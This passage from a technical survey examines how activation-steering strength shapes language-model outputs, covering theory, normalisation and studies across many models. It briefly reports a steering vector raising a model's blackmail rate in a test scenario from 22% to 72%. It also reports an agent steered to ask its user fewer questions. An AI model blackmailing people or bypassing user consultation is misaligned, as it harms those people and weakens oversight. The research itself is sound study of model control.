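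This reversal needs at least three tokens. With two tokens whose slopes are constant, the derivative is $p(1-p)(m_1 - m_2)$, whose sign never changes, so the curve for a single question is a logistic S and can't turn back. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) describes such curves by two numbers, the strength at which the probability reaches one half and the steepness. An average over many questions can still rise and then fall, as sycophancy did in the Llama 2 results of Panickssery and colleagues, if some questions are anti-steerable and their curves drop later than the others rise.

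### Difference-in-means steering in a simplified model

The example took the slopes as given. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive them for difference-in-means vectors in a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, using a model simple enough to solve exactly.

Like the model of Jiang and colleagues, theirs has no layers, only a freely adjustable vector for each context and a matrix that turns these vectors into logits. The vocabulary is split into separate groups of equal size, such as lowercase, uppercase and Greek letters, and each group counts as one concept. Every context contains tokens from only one group. A token $z$ follows each context from its own group with probability $a_z$ and every other context with a smaller probability $b_z$. They assume perfect training, so the model reproduces these probabilities exactly.

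Perfect training means that each logit equals the logarithm of the true probability, apart from a constant that the softmax cancels. A difference between average activations therefore becomes a difference between average log-probabilities. The slope of token $z$ is

$$M(z) = \operatorname*{mean}_{c \,\in\, \text{positive}} \log p(z \mid c) \; - \operatorname*{mean}_{c \,\in\, \text{negative}} \log p(z \mid c)$$

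and its steered probability is proportional to $p(z \mid c)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}$. For tokens of the target concept, $M(z) = \log(a_z / b_z)$, which is always positive. For all other tokens it is zero or negative.

The slope depends on how specific a word is to the concept, not on how common it is. Suppose "happy" has a probability of 10% in joyful contexts and 1% in ordinary ones, while "ecstatic" has 0.1% and 0.001%. Their slopes are $\log 10 = 2.3$ and $\log 100 = 4.6$. In an ordinary context, "happy" is 1,000 times as likely as "ecstatic" before steering. At $\alpha = 1$ it is 100 times as likely, at $\alpha = 3$ the two are equally likely, and at $\alpha = 4$ "ecstatic" is 10 times as likely. Strong steering thus favours the most distinctive words over those people usually use to express the concept.

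Under the formula, when the negative examples and the prompt all come from one opposite concept, steering at $\alpha = 1$ also produces the correct predictions for a text that expresses the target concept. The target tokens move from $b_z$ to exactly $a_z$, the opposite concept's tokens move from $a_z$ to $b_z$, and the rest stay where they were. At any greater strength, the model makes predictions that are not correct for any context in its training data.

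To work out how every token's probability changes, Taimeskhanov and colleagues differentiate the average slope. Its derivative is the variance of the slopes across tokens, which can't be negative:

$$\frac{d \bar M}{d\alpha} = \operatorname{Var}(M) \ge 0$$

Since the average slope only rises, it overtakes each token's slope at most once. Each token's probability therefore rises to a single peak and then falls, except that tokens with the highest slope always gain probability and tokens with the lowest always lose it. This holds for any softmax whose logits change linearly with $\alpha$, not just for the artificial vocabulary.

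Because target tokens have positive slopes and others don't, every token outside the concept peaks before any token inside it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues infer that there is a useful range of strengths, in which concept words are still gaining probability, other words are losing it, and no single token dominates yet. The location of this range depends on the prompt because the peaks depend on the starting probabilities. If "the" had started at 5 instead of 3 in the heat example, "warm" would have peaked at $\alpha = 3.5$ instead of 2.5.

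### The probability of a whole concept

Let $P$ be the total probability of a concept's tokens. Adding up the derivatives of those tokens gives

$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha} = P\,(1-P)\,\big(\bar M_{\text{inside}} - \bar M_{\text{outside}}\big)$$

where the two averages cover tokens inside and outside the concept. For the target concept the first is positive and the second isn't, so $P$ always rises, even while most of its tokens are past their peaks. If the gap between the averages were constant, the curve would be exactly logistic. In the heat example the gap widens from 1.12 to 1.98 between $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 6$ as "hot" replaces "warm", which makes the upper part of the S steeper than the lower.

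Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the result as a hyperbolic tangent (a rescaled logistic function) of a quantity that itself varies with $\alpha$. Any curve between 0 and 1 can be written in that form, so the formula alone doesn't guarantee a clean S-shaped curve. The stronger findings are that the target concept rises steadily and that its log-odds can't grow faster than the largest difference between two slopes.

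Other concepts do worse. A concept whose tokens have the lowest slopes of all declines throughout. One that contains neither the highest nor the lowest slopes loses all its probability when $\alpha$ is large in either direction. (The paper's commentary describes this case as a return to the unsteered value, but the limit in its theorem is zero.)

Park and colleagues, by contrast, predict that correct steering leaves unrelated concepts alone. Much of this disagreement comes from what counts as a concept. Park's prediction is about concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language. In the simplified model, each token belongs to only one concept, so one concept can gain probability only if others lose it. How researchers measure change also matters. If a concept's probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, it has increased a hundredfold, but a researcher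 who counts the concept in a few hundred sampled texts would see no change.

### The cost to other predictions

To measure the damage that steering does, Taimeskhanov and colleagues use cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens that actually come next. Lower is better. For small $\alpha$ they prove that it increases by approximately

$$\Delta \text{CE} \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, \overline{\operatorname{Var}(M)}$$

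where the variance is that of the slopes under the unsteered predictions, averaged over contexts. Doubling a small strength quadruples the damage. In the heat example, if the unsteered probabilities are the true ones, the variance is 0.069. The formula then predicts an increase of 0.035 at $\alpha = 1$, whereas the actual increase is 0.055, so the quadratic rule is already failing.

The loss has no term proportional to $\alpha$ because a perfectly trained model sits at the minimum, where the curve is flat. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' conclusion that steering necessarily harms overall performance depends on this assumption of perfect training. A real model stops short of the minimum, so a very small push in some direction could in principle reduce its loss.

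*Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) had reached a similar conclusion by a different method. It proves that a behaviour score from −1 to 1 stays above a curve shaped like a hyperbolic tangent, and that the probability of answering an unrelated question correctly stays below a curve that falls quadratically near zero strength. The second bound assumes that the vector affects right and wrong answers at random. Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe their theory as the first account of how a performance measure depends on steering strength. That is true for cross-entropy, but the claim overlooks this earlier bound. Both theories favour small strengths, because at first the benefit grows in proportion to $\alpha$ and the harm only in proportion to $\alpha^2$.

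### Normalisation

The simplified model leaves out the rescaling step, or normalisation, which a transformer applies to the input of each attention and feed-forward step and once more before the final matrix. One common version, RMSNorm, divides the activation by its length and then multiplies each coordinate by a fixed number. Ignoring those fixed numbers, suppose an activation has length 10 and a researcher adds $\alpha$ times a perpendicular vector of length 1. By Pythagoras the new length is $\sqrt{100 + \alpha^2}$, so after division the component along the vector is

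$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{100 + \alpha^2}}$$

| $\alpha$ | Component along the vector | Component along the original activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.10 |

The first 10 units of strength raise the component along the vector by 0.71, but the next 20 raise it by only 0.24. Over those 30 units, the original activation, which carries what the model has computed from the prompt, shrinks to less than a third of its original share. Strong steering therefore removes much of the context while adding little more of the concept.

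Taimeskhanov and colleagues follow this to its limit in a full transformer. With $h$ as the activation at the steered layer, the logits are

$$y(\alpha) = \text{Norm}\big(h + \alpha v + R(\alpha)\big)\, W^{\top}$$

where $W$ is the final matrix and $R(\alpha)$ is the sum of everything that the later layers add. Each of those layers normalises its input first, so its output stays within a fixed bound however large $\alpha$ becomes. The term $\alpha v$ has no such bound and eventually swamps the other two:

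$$y(\alpha) \to \text{Norm}(v)\, W^{\top} \quad \text{as } \alpha \to \infty$$

The result no longer depends on the activation $h$, so the model makes the same prediction after every prompt. When the vector is added at every position, the model also makes the same prediction after every word it writes, so it produces strings of related words without grammar. The proof makes no assumptions about concepts or training data and applies even to a random vector. It doesn't give the strength at which the prompt stops mattering.

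With normalisation, the logits settle at finite values as $\alpha$ grows, so many tokens can keep some probability and the cross-entropy levels off. In the simplified model, the probability incorrectly ends up entirely on the tokens with the highest slope, and the cross-entropy keeps growing in proportion to $\alpha$.

Log-odds can help show whether a response curve bends because of softmax competition or normalisation. Softmax competition alone leaves the log-odds between any two tokens a straight line, however strong the steering, but normalisation flattens them. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports log-odds that are straight at small strengths and then flatten, so softmax competition can't be the only cause. Xu and colleagues favour a different explanation, that strong steering takes activations off the activation manifold (the region that natural activations occupy),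 so later layers process them badly. Their formula fits the curves closely, but it has up to nine adjustable parameters and would fit almost any curve that rises and levels off, so the close fit isn't evidence against normalisation.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) report a result in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* that fits the normalisation limit well. They asked models yes-or-no questions about a persona, and at very large steering strengths the average probability of the answer that matched the persona approached 50%. "Yes" was the matching answer to half of the questions. If "Yes" has the same probability $q$ whatever the prompt, the average is $\tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q)$, which is 50% for any $q$. A model that had stopped working might give the same figure, so the result doesn't rule out the explanation of Xu and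 colleagues.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, provide more direct evidence that models encode concepts mainly in an activation's direction rather than its length. They trained probes for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment on seven models. Probes given activations scaled to length 1 did nearly as well as probes given the originals, while probes given only the length were close to chance. The first column of components in the table is therefore a reasonable guide to how much of a concept steering adds. The same $\alpha$ also has different effects on different tokens, because their activations differ in length. At $\alpha = 10$, an activation of length 20 reaches a component of 0.45, compared with 0.71 for one of length 10. Lengths vary much more in Gemma than in most Llama and Qwen layers.

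Length still matters for fluency. Aparin and Gaintseva turned activations until their cosine similarity with the concept direction was 0.7, then varied only the length. Activations 20% longer than before steering gave more fluent predictions than activations kept at their original length, with almost no change in the concept. This is compatible with normalisation because each layer adds its output to the stream itself, not to the normalised copy, so later layers change a longer activation less.

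In one model, normalisation weakened steering at particular layers. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that trained steering vectors were less effective at layers 23 and 24 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B than at neighbouring layers. Inserting the vector just after the normalisation at the start of layer 25 largely removed the deficit. Either part of the normalisation could be responsible, the division by length or the multiplication of each coordinate by a fixed number.

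### Tests on real models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. The twelve concepts included traits such as joy, evil and sycophancy and topics such as mathematics and medicine. Another model wrote 500 texts expressing each concept. The negative set was usually 500 texts that the tested model generated from an empty prompt.

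Of the eight most likely next words at $\alpha = 200$, most had peaked in probability at a lower strength and a few had risen all the way from $\alpha = 0$, as predicted. When the vector was added at a middle or late layer, these words suited the concept, such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy. When it was added at an early layer, they were often unrelated to the concept.

The theory did less well at predicting which words end up most probable. In the simplified model, these are the words with the highest slopes, calculated from the model's predictions on the positive and negative texts. In real models, this was generally true only for steering at the final layer. With steering at intermediate layers, token probabilities still rise and fall, but the slopes no longer identify the most probable words because later layers transform the vector before it reaches the logits.

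As predicted, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text formed a U around $\alpha = 0$ in every model and levelled off at large strengths in both directions. The U supports the quadratic formula, and the levelling off supports the normalisation limit, since the simplified model predicts unlimited growth. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, also fell as the strength increased.

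The prediction that concept probability follows an S-shaped curve held less consistently. At each strength, Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 continuations of 12 prompts and had a language model judge whether each text expressed the concept. They describe the prediction as "partially verified (more often true than false)". Curves were erratic for early layers and less regular in Llama 2 than in the other models, and a difficult concept such as lying gave a less clean curve than joy. In some cases, punctuation marks became the most likely tokens over a range of strengths, and the output degenerated before any concept words could become the most likely. This cannot happen in the simplified model, where no token outside the concept can have a positive slope.

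One departure from the theory came partly from the judge. Steering the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 towards evil made the measured probability rise, dip and rise again. The early rise came from texts with words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge counted as evil. A stricter prompt, with examples of sad but harmless text, removed most of the early peak. The correction is reasonable, but it was made after the curve was seen to contradict the theory, and a curve that agrees with the theory could contain the same kind of error. With the original prompt, the judge accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a text that made no sense. A high concept probability at large $\alpha$ can therefore come from either a joyful reply or a list of joyful words.

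## Measured responses to increasing steering strength

The shape of a response curve depends on how researchers measure steering strength and how they judge the output. Raw values of $\alpha$ aren't comparable across layers and models, so researchers need a common unit to compare curves.

### Strength relative to activation length

The usual solution is to scale the steering vector to length 1 and state the strength as a fraction $c$ of the typical activation length $\bar r$ at the chosen layer:

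$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\bar r\,\hat v$$

where $\hat v$ is the rescaled vector. If activations are typically 50 units long, $c = 0.2$ adds a vector 10 units long. Sofroniew and colleagues use the average length over a large dataset. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, average it over 10,000 web documents, and Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, takes the median over a set of reference texts. These conventions are close enough for rough comparisons.

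Relative strength $c$ also determines how much normalisation makes the response nonlinear. For a steering vector perpendicular to the activation, the component along that vector after normalisation is $c/\sqrt{1+c^2}$, which is almost equal to $c$ for values up to about 0.2 but only 0.71 at $c = 1$.

The unit still affects comparisons between layers. Suppose one unit of raw $\alpha$ raises a score by 0.02 at both an early layer, where activations have length 10, and a late layer, where they have length 50. The slopes per unit of $c$ are then 0.2 and 1, so the late layer looks five times as steerable. Yu and colleagues therefore compare layers of the same model in raw units and use relative strength only to compare models.

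### Steerability and model size

Using the same raw steering strength on every model can produce a misleading trend. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, audited 17 open models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. To steer towards a concept such as Paris, they used the average activation on a few sentences about Paris minus the average on neutral sentences. They first followed a common procedure, applying the raw vector at one fixed layer with one fixed coefficient and measuring the probability of the target word's first token. With this procedure, steering seemed to become steadily more effective as model size increased across the Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

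The raw vectors, however, were between 12% and 27% as long as the activations, depending on the model. If the effect were proportional to relative strength, this difference alone could make one model look more than twice as steerable as another. But the percentage rises and falls as models get larger, so the difference in relative length can't explain the whole trend.

Wu and colleagues therefore also changed the measure and the choice of layer. They measured how much steering raised the log-probability of words linked to Paris relative to words linked to Tokyo, on neutral prompts such as "My favourite … is". They chose the layer and the relative strength using some of their 24 concepts and tested these choices on the rest. Steering worked at every model size. Its estimated effect now rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size, but this trend was not significant (95% confidence interval −0.11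 to 0.73).

The choice of layer could even have produced the opposite conclusion. The table gives the share of concepts that passed all the controls, including a comparison with random directions:

| Qwen3 model | Layer two-thirds of the way through, $c = 1$ | Layer and strength chosen on other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 50% | 71% |
| 1.7 billion | 88% | 100% |
| 4 billion | 25% | 79% |
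| 8 billion | 50% | 79% |
| 14 billion | 25% | 75% |

The selection procedure picked a layer about 80% of the way through in every model, so the fixed layer was too early for all five. A researcher who used only the fixed setting might have reported that larger models are harder to steer.

Correcting the units, the measure and the setting shows that these data don't establish a trend, but it doesn't rule one out. Wu and colleagues overstate the result when they write that correcting any one of the three removes the apparent growth. With the better measure but raw units and a fixed setting, the slope was 0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.62 that barely includes zero, and the fully corrected slope was larger, at 0.31. They acknowledge in their limitations that a trend remains possible, and estimate that ruling out a slope of 0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models.

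Their experiments also measured the effect of steering at strengths up to eight times the length of the activation. The effect rose, peaked at a low or intermediate strength, and then fell. The location of the peak varied between models. Softmax competition is an unlikely cause of the fall, because it keeps the log-odds between two tokens linear in the steering strength. Something in the later layers must have changed how the vector affected the two sets of words.

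### Straight lines over a short range

The straightest curves come from a much narrower range of strengths. Yu and colleagues used moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they made a steering vector by averaging the activations on short descriptions of moral violations and subtracting the average on descriptions of people breaking social conventions. They gave 14 models a moral questionnaire and added the vector at the last token of the prompt, using seven strengths from −0.2 to 0.2. They computed the expected answer on a five-point scale from the probabilities of the answer options.

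In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the slopes per unit of raw $\alpha$ were:

| Foundation | Slope |
|---|---|
| Care | 0.239 |
| Fairness | 0.191 |
| Sanctity | 0.187 |
| Loyalty | 0.081 |
| Authority | 0.041 |

A straight line accounted for more than 97% of the variation in the score for care, fairness and sanctity ($R^2 > 0.97$), and for at least 90% for all five foundations. The effect on authority was therefore very small but still roughly proportional to steering strength.

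These results are weaker evidence for proportional steering than the $R^2$ values suggest. For each foundation, Yu and colleagues picked the layer with the steepest slope, but only from layers where $R^2$ was at least 0.9, which excluded layers with clearly curved responses. They also chose the steering range to avoid damage. Within that range, scores on the MMLU knowledge test fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked, whereas at ±0.4 two models lost more than four. Almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough range, and the formula for normalisation predicts hardly any bending below 0.2. The models also only chose between five options, so they produced no text that could become incoherent.

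Yu and colleagues suggest that authority responds weakly because training a model to follow instructions makes compliance part of its ordinary social norms. Subtracting those norms would then remove most of what the authority vector should contain. In an experiment with sparse autoencoders, steering with the ten entries most similar to the authority vector raised the slope from 0.041 to 0.234. The model can evidently shift its answers about authority, which supports the idea that the original vector caused the weak response. However, this kind of steering lowered MMLU scores by up to 3.45 points at ±0.2, compared with 0.6 for the ordinary vectors.

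### Falling scores and falling coherence

Results differ for free-form text over a wider range of strengths. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, sycophancy, personas such as a vegan advocate, public figures such as Marie Curie, and formatting habits such as double spacing. They added difference-in-means vectors at layer 15 with raw coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored every answer from 0 to 100 for the behaviour, coherence and relevance to the question.

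On average, the behaviour score rose to a peak at low to moderate coefficients and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell from the start and approached zero at the largest coefficients. For a minority of behaviours, mostly formatting habits, the behaviour score kept rising with stronger steering. This is unsurprising for habits like double spacing, which don't require the text to make sense.

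A declining behaviour score doesn't prove that the concept itself is weakening in the model. For example, suppose incoherent answers always score zero for the behaviour, while coherent ones show it more strongly at every step:

| Strength | Coherent answers | Behaviour score of coherent answers | Average over all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100% | 20 | 20 |
| Moderate | 80% | 60 | 48 |
| High | 50% | 90 | 45 |
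| Very high | 10% | 100 | 10 |

The average behaviour score peaks at moderate strength even though steering keeps strengthening the behaviour in coherent answers. To tell whether the average falls because the behaviour weakens or because more answers become incoherent, a researcher would have to report the behaviour score for coherent answers separately. Bas and Novak report the average of each score over all answers, which can't distinguish these two causes.

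The judge model can also distort the curve. Bas and Novak treated an answer as missing if GPT-4.1 refused to score it or put little probability on any number. If this happened more often with broken text, the averages at high strengths would leave out some of the worst answers and understate the decline.

Bas and Novak conclude in their title that steering works for traits but not for knowledge. Steering scored slightly higher than asking Llama to adopt the behaviour for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) and for misaligned behaviours such as deception (71.3 against 69.4). It scored much lower for personas (67.1 against 88.7) and public figures (51.4 against 89.1). But in the experiment that varied the coefficient, personas and formatting habits reached the highest peaks, while personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower and began to decline at lower coefficients. Bas and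 Novak don't reconcile the two rankings. Public figures did worst in both, so the part of the conclusion about knowledge is the best supported.

They also varied the number of examples used to compute the vector. With the vegan persona, vectors from more examples could be used with larger coefficients before the text broke down. Sampling noise would explain this result, since it shrinks as examples are added. The curves can't be compared directly with those from studies that use relative strength, because these coefficients are raw.

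### Three shapes in one model

Counting a model's actions avoids the need for a judge. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B while it worked as an agent on 50 tasks. It could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user a question. Yap trained linear probes for five traits on the entries of sparse autoencoders and converted the probes' weights back into steering vectors. Most vectors were tested at strengths of 1, 2 and 3 only. With the vector added at every token position, the averages per task were:

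| Vector | Strength | Questions to the user | Other tool calls | Tasks with no tool call at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.04 | 0.30 | 38% |
| Autonomy | 1 | 1.46 | 0.88 | 22% |
| Autonomy | 2 | 0.12 | 2.10 | 30% |
| Autonomy | 3 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 36% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Tool use | 1 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 52% |
| Tool use | 2 | 0.34 | 1.48 | 58% |
| Tool use | 3 | 0.26 | 4.00 | 26% |
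| Deference | 1 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 58% |
| Deference | 2 | 0.38 | 1.22 | 46% |
| Deference | 3 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The autonomy vector increased tool calls other than questions to the user at strengths of 1 to 3. Questions to the user became somewhat more frequent at 1, though not significantly, and almost disappeared at 2 and 3. At 5 the model stopped using tools entirely. The deference vector also increased the other tool calls at first, but stopped them completely at 3. It also reduced questions to the user, which made the model less deferential by Yap's own measure.

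Yap describes the response to the tool-use vector as a phase transition, in which the model passes through an unstable state into a new way of behaving. The evidence is in the last column, where the share of tasks without any tool call rose from 38% to 58% and then dropped to 26%. At strength 3 the model mostly searched the web. The average number of other tool calls, however, rose at every step, and by more each time. Yap's standardised effect size for those calls, which divides the change in the average by the variation between tasks, fell from 0.63 at strength 2 to 0.39 at strength 3. The average nearly tripled over the same step, so the variation must have grown by a larger factor, and a few tasks with dozens of searches probably account for much of the increase. With only three strengths and 50 tasks, it is hard to tell an abrupt switch from a steep curve.

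Yap reports pure suppression for the persistence and risk-taking vectors, meaning that the model asked fewer questions as the strength increased but did not replace them with other actions. Another table in the paper shows small increases in other tool calls for both vectors at strength 2, with effect sizes of 0.25 and 0.26. Neither increase is significant, so it is safer to say that these vectors produced no clear new behaviour.

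These cases show that counting actions can also mislead. Yap scores a task as autonomous if the model never asks the user a question, so a model that has collapsed and makes no tool calls is scored as autonomous. This helps to explain why the persistence and risk-taking vectors had larger effects on the autonomy score than the autonomy vector did.

The strengths are also difficult to compare with those in other studies. Yap gives the change at strength 3 for tool use as 12.8 times the "RMS norm" of the residual stream. If this means the length of a whole activation, the relative strength is 12.8. If it means the typical size of a single coordinate, the relative strength is about 0.28 (12.8 divided by $\sqrt{2048}$, because each activation has 2,048 coordinates). The effect also depends on which tokens the vector is added to. Adding the autonomy vector to the generated tokens but not the prompt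 had no detectable effect at strength 1 or 2.

### Mathematical concepts

Gangloff's study, from November 2026, uses a single unit to measure steering strengths from those with no effect to those that cause complete breakdown. It tests mathematical concepts in two reasoning models that DeepSeek built from Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. A different model wrote up to 90 short texts using each concept. Each concept's vector is the average activation at the last token of its texts, minus the average over all the concepts.

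Gangloff expected the largest effect from steering a text towards a more general concept than its subject. Every square is a rectangle, for example, so a text about squares can include more or less about rectangles. The main test used twelve such pairs. While the model generated text about the specific concept, Gangloff added or subtracted the vector for the general one, at 15 strengths from 0.005 to 2 times the median activation length.

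Gangloff fed the finished text back into the model without steering and recorded the text's average projection onto the concept vector. This average is the readout, and it is expressed in units of its standard deviation across unsteered texts. Gangloff measured damage to the text as the increase in average $-\log p$ per token under the unsteered model.

| Response of the general concept's readout | 7-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
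|---|---|---|
| No clear change | below about 0.24 (subtracting) or 0.36 (adding) | below about 0.15 |
| Moves in the steering direction | up to 0.55 | 0.15 to 0.55 |
| Text badly damaged | at 0.85 | at 0.85 |
| No longer follows the steering direction | from 1.3 | from 1.3 |

Steering does some damage even within the effective window. Gangloff counts a text as degraded when the damage reaches 0.2. By strength 0.55, damage was about 0.25 in the larger model and 0.5 in the smaller one. A damage of 0.5 means that the unsteered model typically gives each token a probability about 1.6 times lower. At strength 0.85, damage was between 0.7 and 1.4.

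Above the window, the readout reversed. From strength 1.3, subtracting the concept vector raised the readout by between 28 and 209 standard deviations instead of lowering it. Adding the vector changed it by between −12 and +3, and at strength 2 the readout was below its unsteered value in both models. This doesn't mean that subtracting a concept eventually produces it, because the readouts of the other concepts rose too, and the one that Gangloff had subtracted ranked only between 62nd and 68th out of 136. Subtracting the vector had reduced the texts to stray punctuation, and adding it had reduced them to repeated connecting words. The readout of such text no longer measures how much the text is about the concept.

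The kind of nonsense depends on the vector. Gangloff also tried vectors made by subtracting the average activation on general mathematical texts instead of the average over all concepts. These vectors shared a large component, and at strength 1.3 they produced text in which 94% of the words were connectives such as "So", "Therefore" and "Let", which random vectors didn't do. The shared component seems to represent the style of a mathematical derivation, a confound that becomes obvious only when steering is strong enough to override everything else.

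Inside the window, steering changed the readout much more than it changed the text. At strength 0.3, on ordinary questions such as "How many seconds are in a week?", the vector moved its own concept's readout in the right direction for 48 of 53 concepts in the larger model and 36 of 53 in the smaller. But in the smaller model, the concept's name appeared at most once in 10,000 words, with or without steering.

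To find out whether the change was too subtle to notice, Gangloff tested the measures on texts with a known amount of added content. Adding one sentence about the concept, without naming it, raised the readout by 0.15. A judge model that compared the edited text with the original usually detected the addition. Its probability of rating the edited text as more about the concept was 0.33 higher than its probability of rating the original that way. Steering at a strength of 0.55 raised the readout by 0.21, but the difference in the judge's probabilities was at most 0.01. Steering had therefore moved the text along the concept vector without adding anything the judge detected as the concept.

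Steering had a visible effect where the concept was already relevant. In the smaller model's texts about the specific concepts, the name of the general one appeared this often per 100 words:

| Strength | Vector subtracted | Vector added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.73 |

When Gangloff added the vector, most of the increase in frequency occurred by a strength of 0.36. When Gangloff subtracted it, the frequency fell more between 0.36 and 0.55 than between 0 and 0.36. Two strengths are too few to determine the shape of either curve, but neither is obviously proportional to strength.

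The judge detected the subtraction only weakly and the addition not at all, but it is unreliable on these texts. When Gangloff inserted sentences that were about the general concept but didn't name it, the judge rated the text as less about that concept, just as it did with unrelated sentences. There were also only about 70 comparisons at each strength, so the margin of error was about 0.15. The failure to detect an effect here is therefore weak evidence that there was none. The judge's results on the ordinary questions are more informative because it had proved sensitive enough there.

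### Vectors that write the concept's name

Gangloff attributes the weak effect to the angle between the concept vector and a word's writing vector, which is the direction that raises the word's logit the most when added at a given layer. One can estimate the writing vector by averaging, over many ordinary texts, how small changes at that layer affect the final activation. If the two vectors have a cosine similarity of $\cos\theta$, steering at strength $c$ moves the activation by only $c \cos\theta$ along the writing vector.

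For mathematical concepts, the median cosine between the concept vector and the writing vector was 0.02 in the smaller model and 0.01 in the larger one, about the same as for two random directions. For 48 emotions, whose vectors Gangloff computed in the same way, the average was 0.06 in the smaller model and 0.09 in the larger one. At a cosine of 0.01 or 0.02, the concept vector must be applied at 50 to 100 times the strength of the writing vector to raise the name's logit equally, which is far beyond the strength at which the text becomes incoherent. Emotion vectors must be applied at 11 to 18 times the strength.

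Gangloff checked this by ranking all tokens by how much each vector raised their log-probability. The table gives the median rank of the first token of the concept's name, at strengths of 0.36 and 0.55:

| Concept vector | 7-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 46–60 | 20–40 |
| Mathematical concepts named by a common word, such as "ring" | 160–200 | 1,900–3,700 |
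| Other mathematical concepts | 1,500–3,800 | 16,000–29,000 |

Writing vectors ranked the concept's name first. Across 48 mathematical concepts, those with larger cosines tended to have better ranks (the cosine's correlations with the logarithm of the rank were −0.75 and −0.85). The ten concepts with the largest cosines had median ranks of 13 and 131, so being mathematical doesn't prevent a concept from having an effective vector.

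This explanation accounts for names better than for content, since a text can be about rings without using the word "ring". Most of the mathematical names also have more than one token, and for those Gangloff used only the first. But the gap remained when the comparison was limited to single-token names. Gangloff suggests that the gap exists because an emotion affects most of the words in a text, whereas a mathematical text often continues with connecting words that are the same for any topic. This suggestion is still untested.

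Steering was weak even though the models' activations contained the relevant mathematical information. Gangloff trained a linear probe to tell true statements such as "$\mathbb{Z}$ is an abelian group" from false ones in which the object belonged only to a more general category. Its AUROC was about 0.85 in the smaller model and 0.98 in the larger, even for categories absent from the probe's training data. The concept vectors, computed by averaging activations at the last tokens of topical texts, did not capture this information and were close to chance at identifying which objects belonged to a category. A difference in means did much better (0.82 to 0.89) when Gangloff computed it from yes-or-no questions and read the activation at the name of the object.

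### Emotion vectors

Anthropic's emotion vectors have much larger effects than the mathematical vectors, at much smaller strengths. In one scenario Gangloff cites from the study by Sofroniew and colleagues, steering at 0.05 raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%. The mathematical vectors didn't change the readout at that strength. Gangloff calls the comparison only indicative, because the models, layers and measures all differ.

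The starting probability is one reason for caution, because going from 22% to 72% multiplies the odds by about nine, and the same multiplication would leave a very rare word too rare to notice. Gangloff's emotion vectors give a fairer comparison, since they come from the same models and layers as the mathematical vectors, and they also promote the concept's name far more than the mathematical vectors do.

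Sofroniew and colleagues also measured how emotion vectors change Claude Sonnet 4.5's preferences. They asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and converted its choices into Elo scores. Steering at strength 0.5 on the words that named an activity raised its score by an average of 212 points with the "blissful" vector and lowered it by an average of 303 with the "hostile" vector. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen two activities equally often, steering one of them would change how often it was chosen over the other from 50% to 77% with "blissful" and to 15% with "hostile".

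Across 35 emotions, the size of this effect had a correlation of 0.85 with how well each emotion's projection had predicted the model's preferences without steering. This correlation compares different vectors at one strength, and the blackmail result compares one strength with no steering, so neither shows what happens when the strength of a single vector doubles.

### Graded language

Researchers can use ordinary language to test whether steering strength corresponds to degrees of meaning. "Some pets sleep in the sun" strongly suggests that not all do, while "the soup is warm" only faintly suggests that it isn't hot. Linguists call these suggestions scalar implicatures, and experiments with human readers have measured how their strength varies from word to word.

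Cho (2026), in *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, collected 121 word pairs such as "some" and "all" and sorted them into five grades by the strength of the implicature. For each pair, Cho used three versions of a sentence, one with the weaker word ("Some pets…"), one with the stronger word ("All pets…") and one that spells out the implicature ("Not all pets…"). The steering vector points from the "all" version towards the "not all" version. Cho added it to the activations of the "some" sentence and used cosine similarity to check which of the other two versions the result resembled more.

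In all four models tested, steering every word pair at the same strength shifted most sentences towards "not all" but erased the differences between pairs. The correlation between the pairs' preferences before and after steering was between −0.02 and 0.05. When Cho steered pairs with stronger implicatures more strongly, the correlation rose to between 0.27 and 0.39. Cho concludes that the models' activations encode the gradation in implicature strength and that graded steering recovers it.

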